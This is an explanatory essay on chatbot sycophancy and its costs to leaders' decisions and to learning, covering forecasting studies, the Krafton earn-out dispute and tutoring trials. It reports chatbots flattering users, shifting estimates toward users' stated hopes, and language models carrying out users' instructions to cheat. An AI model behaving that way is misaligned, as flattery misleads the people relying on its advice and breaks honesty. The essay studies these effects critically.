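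People didn't seem to notice the sycophancy either. They described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. This is worrying because the harm from flattery depends heavily on whether people know they are being flattered.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that a leader thinks a plan has a 40 percent chance of being good and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot approves of 95 percent of good plans and 80 percent of bad ones. After it approves, the chance that the plan is good is

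chance × approval rate for good plans / (chance × approval rate for good plans + (1 − chance) × approval rate for bad plans)

which is 0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8), or 44 percent. The approval has told her almost nothing. But if she thinks that the chatbot approves of only 30 percent of bad plans, she will put the chance at 68 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 100 such plans, 40 of them good.

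| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot as it is | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| The chatbot as she imagines it | 38 | 18 | 68% |

Suppose she goes ahead with any plan she thinks is more likely good than bad. Without the chatbot, or with an accurate view of it, she would go ahead with none of these plans until she had better evidence. With her mistaken view, she goes ahead with all 86 that it approves. She expects about a third of them to fail, but more than half do.

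The flattery would do her little harm if she allowed for it. She can get a hint of it from the chatbot's approval rate, before she knows how any plan turned out. The chatbot approves of 86 plans in 100, but would approve of 56 if it were as she imagines. Unless nearly all her plans are good, such a high rate means it is flattering her.

An objection from a flattering chatbot deserves much more attention than its approval. This chatbot objects to 2 of the 40 good plans and 12 of the 60 bad ones, so a plan it objects to has only a 14 percent chance of being good.

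Asking the chatbot again makes her error worse. Three approvals from separate advisers, each no better than this chatbot at telling good plans from bad, would raise the chance that the plan is good from 40 to 53 percent. Three approvals from the same chatbot, given the same facts and the same hint about what she wants, may amount to one approval in different words, which leaves the chance at 44 percent. But if she treats them as independent and still believes that the chatbot approves only 30 percent of bad plans, she ends up 95 percent sure that the plan is good.

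These rates are invented, and real ones probably depend on how she asks. If the chatbot approves whenever she sounds enthusiastic, it approves of her good and bad favourite ideas equally often, so its approval is no evidence that an idea is good.

### Why leaders may be more exposed

A manager's staff depend on her for their pay and promotions, so they have reason to soften bad news. By the time she asks a chatbot about Poland, several of them may already have cautiously praised the idea. If the chatbot flatters her too, it does more harm than it would to someone whose colleagues argue with them every day.

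She can also ask a chatbot in private. If she raised Poland at a meeting, the head of sales might mention leasing, and the finance director might ask what happens if the branch loses money for two years. A chatbot mostly works from what she types. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider that person's perspective. A chatbot that was as one-sided about a business plan might fail to mention the employees who would have to carry it out.

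In a November 2025 article from IMD, a business school, Professor Amar Bhidé also argues that language models flatter executives rather than enlighten them. But the argument that leaders are more exposed than other people rests mostly on reasoning. Cheng's participants came from a website for paid studies, and their disputes were about things like leaving someone out, so the experiments don't show whether leaders respond more strongly than others.

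There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A chief executive has a board, lawyers and a finance department that may stop a bad plan, while someone quarrelling with a sister can send the angry message straight away. Leaders who hear flattery at work every day may have learned to discount it.

### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

One experiment did test people in charge. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) described it in *Harvard Business Review*. About 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the chip maker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what it would be in a month. They were then randomly assigned either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to each other. Afterwards, everyone made a new forecast.

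*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts had proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts had proved more accurate.

The result on accuracy depends heavily on one stock in one month. If the ChatGPT users became less accurate by raising their forecasts, and the discussion groups became more accurate by lowering theirs, Nvidia's price probably ended below what most people had first forecast. If the price had soared that month, the same conversations might have made the ChatGPT users more accurate than the discussion groups. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many stocks over many months to find out whether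 ChatGPT generally makes managers' forecasts worse.

The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without advice. People might have raised their forecasts anyway after another look at a rising chart, so we can't tell how much of the $5.11 increase came from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also worked alone, while the other group talked with colleagues. Even without ChatGPT, a manager who read analysts' reports alone might have become more optimistic than one who had to defend her forecast to colleagues.

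ChatGPT users became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, and the researchers concluded from this that ChatGPT had made them overconfident. But decimals are a doubtful measure of confidence after people have used a chatbot. If ChatGPT suggests a 4 percent rise on a price of $132, the result is $137.28, and a manager may type that in without being confident that the forecast is accurate to the cent.

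Çelebi lists several explanations from the study, including that ChatGPT's confident, detailed answers impressed people and that it extrapolated the rise. Flattery isn't among them, and the optimism could have arisen without it.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's forecasts without giving it an opinion to agree with. They started a fresh session each time and removed the companies' names. In one test, they gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for each of 1,283 sets of ten stocks and had it rank the stocks in each set by how well it expected them to do the following week. It relied most on the latest weeks and tended to favour recent winners. In these data, recent winners tended to do worse afterwards, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse.

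GPT-4o was also too optimistic. For 500 randomly chosen cases, Chen and colleagues gave it ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2 percent, while the returns it was given averaged 1.38 percent and the actual next-month returns averaged 1.12 percent. Its range of likely returns was too narrow, containing the actual return 69 percent of the time instead of the intended 80 percent.

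A manager who asked such a model about Nvidia after a long rise would probably have received an optimistic forecast even if she had sounded pessimistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts for the American stock market as a whole, so the pattern wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. However, GPT-4o was less optimistic when given charts of prices than charts of returns, which fits the Nvidia result less well because the managers had seen a price chart.

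Outdated information is another possible cause, since the managers' version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, found that reliance on outdated information, financial misconceptions and other reasoning errors still undermined stock recommendations from four chatbots.

Managers could get a better forecast by hiding their own opinion if ChatGPT was flattering people, but not if it was following the trend. In that case, even asking the model to avoid the bias might not help much. In Chen and colleagues' most successful attempt, GPT-4o reflected on a well-known study of how investors extrapolate and then wrote itself a new prompt, which removed only about 30 percent of the excess. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing a chatbot the same chart many times, varying whether the user hopes for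 a rise or a fall.

### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a leader acting on a chatbot's advice is described in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, a March 2026 opinion by Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million in 2021 and promised up to $250 million more (an earn-out) if the studio's revenue was high enough. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept operational control, and Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct such as fraud.

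In May 2025, Krafton forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earn-out of about $192 million, roughly twice what it thought the studio behind the game was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase of the studio and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He began to consider firing the studio's leaders.

Kim heard plenty of dissent. Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, told him the game was in reasonable shape. On 2 June she warned him that firing the leaders with cause probably wouldn't cancel the earn-out and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT and complained to Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn ..."

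Kim kept asking ChatGPT for advice and, at its suggestion, set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included presenting the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust, locking down the rights to publish the game on the online shop Steam, and preparing material for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. The company sent the three leaders termination letters on 1 July.

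Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave Gill his job back with full authority over the studio and extended the earn-out period by the time he had been out. She left the question of money for a second phase of the case.

ChatGPT clearly influenced how Krafton carried out its plan, but the ruling doesn't show that flattery changed Kim's mind. He was thinking about firing the leaders before he consulted ChatGPT, and its first recorded answer was that the earn-out would be hard to avoid. When he then asked how to win without a deal, it helped him try to do that. This looks more like the compliance in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, where language models carried out most of their users' instructions to cheat.

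The chatbot may also have contributed less than the match between its strategy and Krafton's actions suggests. On 4 June, at about the time Kim was consulting ChatGPT, Krafton's head of strategy circulated a plan with a draft announcement to fans. A company in a dispute like this might well have frozen the release and prepared its legal case without a chatbot's advice.

Flattery isn't ruled out either. Kim's complaint that ChatGPT "starts to answer" in this way might mean its earlier answers had been more hopeful. But he admitted at the trial that he had deleted relevant chat logs, including the log of that exchange, so the court couldn't see how he had put his questions or whether ChatGPT had praised his ideas.

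Ulf Kristersson caused a row in August 2025, while he was Sweden's prime minister, when he told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI for a second opinion (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He said he asked what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite". His spokesperson said he didn't give the tools sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Neither report names a decision that a chatbot changed, so the case shows only that a head of government consulted one and that at least one of his questions invited disagreement.

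Surveys by companies with something to sell add little evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Motley Fool, which sells investment advice. Two thirds of respondents said they had used ChatGPT to help with investment decisions, and 35 percent said they used language models for the final decision on whether to buy or sell. The survey covered only people who already used such tools, and it can't show what they would have done without them.

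### A chatbot that argues back

Defenders of chatbots can reply that a chatbot is useful to a leader whose staff are reluctant to disagree with her, because she can tell it to object. A junior analyst who calls the Polish plan a mistake risks annoying the person who decides on his promotion. With a chatbot, the leader can ask for the ten strongest arguments against the plan at any hour, without putting anyone's career at risk or revealing that she has doubts.

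Cheng and colleagues' live experiment provides some support. When they instructed GPT-4o to treat people's behaviour as unjustified, it did, and those people ended up less sure of themselves and more willing to reconcile than people who used the agreeing version. This means a chatbot can be told to object, and its objections seem to have some influence. But people rated the critical version lower and were less likely to want to use it again, so a leader who starts with a critical chatbot may not use it for long.

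But a chatbot told to object is no better than an agreeable one at telling good plans from bad ones. If it objects to 95 percent of bad plans and 90 percent of good ones, its objection should lower the leader's estimate that a plan is good from 40 percent to only 39. In Cheng's experiment, the critical version condemned people's behaviour whether or not they deserved it, which is as uninformative as praising everybody.

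The chatbot's objections can still be useful if she can check them. If one objection is that Polish restaurants may lease their dishwashers, she can phone a few restaurants and ask, and it no longer matters what led the chatbot to produce it. An objection she can't check, such as that the market "may be less receptive than expected", is little more useful than the verdict alone.

To compare a chatbot properly with staff, researchers would use old business plans whose results they know but the participants and the chatbot don't. Managers would show each plan to their own employees and to a chatbot told to criticise it, and the researchers would count the real problems and false alarms each raised. The chatbot might well find more of the real problems, since employees may hold back criticism to protect their careers. The employees might find problems the chatbot could not know about, such as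 a distributor who is about to go bankrupt.

An employee who thinks a plan is a mistake can also object again, tell the board or refuse to help. Park and ChatGPT both gave Krafton's CEO a frank answer, but when he asked ChatGPT for a strategy in case there was no deal, it wrote him one.

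## Whether design and habits of use can protect skill and judgement

Some ways of using a chatbot seem to protect learning and judgement, at least when somebody enforces them. When experimenters lock the chat window for twenty minutes or limit the chatbot to giving hints, people often learn more or argue more fairly. Remedies that people can ignore have worked less well. Most of the trials involve students or paid volunteers rather than people at work.

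### Thinking first, then asking

Working on a problem before opening the chatbot gives a person something to compare its answer with, and may keep them from exploring only what it mentions. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* with 393 people who played city council members. A company had polluted the town's water and offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a trade union's resolution and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

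About half of the participants had 10 minutes, which felt rushed to people in pilot studies, and the rest had 30. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to have a chatbot running on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented material, repetition and writing errors.

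| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, because starting with the chatbot seems to help people in a hurry and hurt people with time to think. The statistics support only part of that. The effect of when people got the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had, but among people given 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. Among people given 10 minutes, the groups that started with the chatbot scored significantly higher than the group that got it last, but not significantly higher than the group that never had it. The evidence on memory is a little firmer, since people who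 had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes recalled significantly fewer documents than people without it.

Getting the chatbot at the end made essays less one-sided but didn't improve the overall score (5.77 compared with 5.76). With 30 minutes, people who got it at the end and people without a chatbot both made about five arguments on average. If each argument counted for one side or the other, people without a chatbot made about 0.4 arguments for the side they supported less, compared with 0.9 for people who got it at the end. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added about two arguments for it once the chat opened, which also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

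Participants' recorded behaviour fits the idea that an early answer narrows the search. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. Those who began alone came up with about two more arguments of their own in 30 minutes than in 10, while those who began with the chatbot came up with hardly any more.

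Thinking first takes longer. People who never had the chatbot and worked for 30 minutes scored 65 percent higher than people who had it throughout and worked for 10, so they spent three times as long for less than twice the score. The extra time is worth spending on a decision about Poland but not on an email to a supplier. Under a tight deadline, people who waited for the chatbot wrote the worst essays of any group, and 38 percent of them said they made little or no use of it.

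The score also counts arguments, which is only a rough guide to whether someone would decide well. The software locked the chat, so nobody in the experiment chose to wait.

Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, a language model's explanations of maths problems helped students most when they had tried the problems first. In the other, people who used a model throughout a creative writing task had less original ideas than people who got access to it halfway through.

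People can also prepare by learning how to reason about a kind of problem. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work on an assignment, and an exercise in causal reasoning improved the work in a different way. The assignment measured assisted performance, so it is weak evidence of what the students could do alone.

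### Tutors that hold back the answer

A tutor that gives hints leaves students to do the part of the work they learn from. In the Turkish school, this design avoided the loss in learning that an ordinary chatbot caused, but students learned no more than with a textbook.

An AI tutor produced a much better result in a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared the tutor with lessons in which students worked on problems together while the teacher gave feedback. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and his own feedback notes, and instructed it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives average test scores of 4.4 after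 the tutor and 3.6 after the class, from the same starting level.

Holding back the answer therefore doesn't have to slow students down or make them unhappy. But the experiment had no version of the tutor that gave answers freely, so it can't show that holding them back helped. Perhaps students benefited mainly from having a tutor to themselves and working at their own speed. The scores also come from tests that followed the lessons, so they don't show how much the students remembered a month later.

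Chatbot makers now offer everyone something similar. ChatGPT has a "study mode" that guides students with questions and checks their understanding. OpenAI creates this mode by adding instructions to its ordinary model, and acknowledges in *Introducing study mode* that this causes some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour.

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams, and published early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Students with access to study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than those who used Google and YouTube without AI summaries. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into study time.

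The result on one of the two exams is mildly encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so students might have done just as well with that. OpenAI reports no later test and says it is an open question whether the gains last.

To test whether it matters how people use AI, researchers have to give everyone the same AI and randomly steer some of them towards a better way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this. The table shows the steered learners' results on later tests, in standard deviations.

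| How researchers steered people | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish school) | +0.18 |
| Written guidance on using the AI | +0.22 |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Having to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Tutor that supports students step by step | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No gain in exam scores |

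This is the best support so far for the view that the effects depend on how people use the models, because the experiments randomly assigned the kind of help people got. Apart from one very large result, the gains are small to moderate. In the last row's experiment, by Franco and colleagues, students who got the guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't improve, so a change in behaviour may not show that a remedy works.

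Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury College gives tentative evidence about which gains last, although students chose how to use the AI. Those who mostly had it write for them produced essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but scored slightly below that group when writing alone a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the group without AI on the later test, though that lead could be due to chance.

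Only about seven students were in the first group, so its results could easily be due to chance. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the overall advantage of AI access after a week is 0.21 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in an earlier version and just short of statistical significance.

### Making people commit to a view

A program can also hide its advice until the user has made a choice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using an AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful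 thinking. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, such people were already less likely to follow wrong answers.

That AI was not a chatbot, and the closest test with a language model is Zhi and colleagues' experiment, in which a locked chat made people wait but did not make them commit to anything. Zhi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a chatbot ask for the user's initial thoughts or stay locked until a programmer has written down a preliminary approach.

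Forcing people to commit could also backfire, because someone who has just written down an answer may defend it against good advice. Suppose that committing first raises the share of the chatbot's errors that the manager catches from 40 to 60 percent, but doubles the share of right answers she rejects from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose also that she gets half of the rejected questions right herself. If a is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, committing first helps her when

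(1 − a) × 0.2 × 0.5 > a × 0.1 × 0.5, which means a < 2/3

Her accuracy rises from 57.5 to 60 percent with a chatbot that is right half the time, but falls from 87.5 to 84 percent with one that is right nine times in ten. These numbers are invented, but the same effect could make forced commitment look better in a trial with an AI that makes many mistakes than it would be with a current chatbot.

The Nvidia experiment gives another reason for caution. The managers all wrote down a forecast first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still raised theirs on average. We don't know whether they would have raised them further without that first forecast. Writing a forecast down first does create a record, so a manager who finds that nine of her last ten estimates moved towards the chatbot's can check how often the change made them more accurate.

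### Chatbots that agree less

A chatbot that makes its user think hard can still endorse a bad plan. Developers can try to train sycophancy out of a model, for instance by using better example answers. Users can avoid triggering it by not saying what they hope to hear. The manager could ask whether to open a branch in Poland without adding that it looks like the obvious next step.

One participant in Zhi and colleagues' experiment had already drafted an essay against the company's offer, then asked the chatbot only whether the city should accept or reject it. The chatbot listed points for both sides, and the final essay included financial benefits that the draft had left out. This is a single case, and the participant had been looking for support, but the neutral wording gave the chatbot little to agree with.

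A model can do better on a test of sycophancy without its users making better decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that aims to measure the decisions directly. The researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the chatbot shifts its answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance in the wording. They plan to vary both, randomly assign people to the different versions and compare how well they decide. The article reports no results.

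The numerical kind is easy to write down:

reply = chatbot's own estimate + s × (user's guess − chatbot's own estimate)

Here s is 0 for a frank chatbot and 1 for one that repeats the user's guess. Suppose the manager expects to sell 1,000 dishwashers a year in Poland, and the chatbot's own estimate, which is correct, is 400. If s is 0.5, the chatbot replies 700. If she moves halfway towards its reply, she ends up at 850, whereas a frank reply would have brought her down to 700. If she had kept her guess to herself, even the sycophantic chatbot could not have shifted its answer towards it.

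The MIT team suspects that some sycophancy may be useful, because people sometimes respond better to a gentle correction. Under the formula, if the manager finds 400 so absurd that she moves only a tenth of the way towards it, she ends up at 940, which is worse than the 850 she reaches after the softened answer. In this example, the frank answer leaves her with a better estimate as long as she gives it more than half the weight she would give the softened one.

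The researchers suggest matching the level of sycophancy to the person, with more verbal encouragement for a nervous new employee and less for an experienced manager. But people who could choose the setting themselves might pick the version that flatters them, since Cheng's participants gave the critical chatbot lower ratings and were less keen to return to it. LaMontagne reports that some companies already offer a menu of personalities but reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

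### Habits at work

A firm can adopt some safeguards without waiting for developers. It can have people write down their own estimates before they consult a chatbot, name someone to argue against a plan, and keep some work free of chatbots. All three ideas come from older research on groups and automation, and the evidence for using them with chatbots is indirect.

Independent estimates are useful because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the firm combines the estimates. If the manager, her sales director and her finance director all ask the same chatbot about Poland before they meet, the firm has closer to one estimate than three. They can easily avoid this by sending each other their figures before asking the chatbot. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, thinking first and asking later produced the most balanced of the well-argued essays, which offers some support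 for this order, but the participants all worked alone.

Appointing someone to argue against a plan may be less useful than it sounds. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that someone who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone playing the part. A chatbot told to object is always playing the part, as is a colleague whose turn it is to find fault. A firm would probably do better to find out who already doubts the plan, such as an employee who has been talking to a distributor, and let that person speak first.

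Aviation is the closest model for regular unaided work, because pilots sometimes fly by hand to stay in practice. In 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

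If office work is similar, the manager's ability to build a spreadsheet may last longer than her ability to notice that a market estimate makes no sense. So an unaided exercise should include judging the estimates as well as doing the sums. Zhi and colleagues also recommend periodic practice without a chatbot, but their experiment was too short to test this.

The time lost to unaided work is easier to estimate than the benefit. If a chatbot cuts a market analysis from ten hours to five, doing every tenth analysis without it raises the average to five and a half hours, so a firm would lose a tenth of the time it had saved. It is unclear whether one analysis in ten is enough to keep the skill, and the answer may differ between a trainee and somebody with fifteen years of practice.

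### One click away

Liu and colleagues object that measures like these can't do much while instant answers remain available everywhere. The best evidence on this comes from *One Click Away*, a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy. Schools gave students access to Khanmigo, which was set to coach them instead of giving answers, during daily remedial maths sessions.

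Access to Khanmigo raised maths achievement by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Nearly all the students (96 percent) tried it, but a typical student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in just 17 percent of sessions where they got something wrong. The estimated effect of active use for a full year was 0.14 standard deviations, so students seem to have missed about half of the possible benefit by using it irregularly. Even that larger gain may not be due to the AI, because students gain about as much from Khan Academy's exercises without it.

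This supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but for a somewhat different reason. They worry that people will leave a strict tutor for a chatbot that gives answers, whereas most of these students had the coach available, got something wrong and didn't ask it anything.

Designers can respond by making help start automatically. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a seven-week trial on Eedi, a maths platform. For some pupils, a wrong answer to the first question of a unit opened a chat with a tutor, while others got a written hint. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 took part and that the AI tutoring improved their results. But a human tutor checked each of the AI's messages before the pupil saw it, which makes this far more expensive than a chatbot alone.

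When both kinds of help are available, people's choices vary with their reasons for learning. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, participants received flat pay and had no use for fractions afterwards, and about six in ten of those given GPT-5 mainly asked it for answers. At Middlebury, where students could win prizes for correct answers, 61 percent of those who used the AI worked with it throughout, 9 percent had it do the work and 27 percent did both. The groups also differed in age, education and task, so the prizes may explain only part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that grading an unaided exam instead of the homework may change how students use chatbots more than a lecture on good habits would.

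When Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how AI affects learning, 55 percent said unprompted that it depends on how people use it, and 43 percent mentioned shortcuts, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to good habits. But people may not notice when they take shortcuts themselves. Only 17 percent of the students with access said they had used AI to draft text, while 29 percent had done so according to the chat logs.

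Developers could make the better kind of help the default. Zhi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could detect when a task calls for critical thinking and offer to switch to something like study mode, or ask how much time the user has. Users would then not have to remember the habit when they are tempted to skip it. But this would annoy people who just want an answer, and they could still get one from a competitor's chatbot.

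Chatbot makers have mixed incentives to protect users' skills. OpenAI says it plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models, and schools are customers who may insist on evidence of learning. But a company that judges its chatbot by users' satisfaction with each reply has little reason to make them struggle, which is why Liu and colleagues want developers to train models for users' long-term benefit. They also think it is worth testing whether a chatbot that teaches through questions could avoid the loss of persistence they found.

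A larger test is under way in Estonia, where OpenAI, the University of Tartu and a Stanford group are studying nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no long-term results were available. The project will track persistence, recall and other measures, largely by using software to rate students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students also take standard tests of thinking and memory through ChatGPT. Exam scores are the measure most likely to show what students can do without the chatbot, but OpenAI says it will use them only where its partners supply them.
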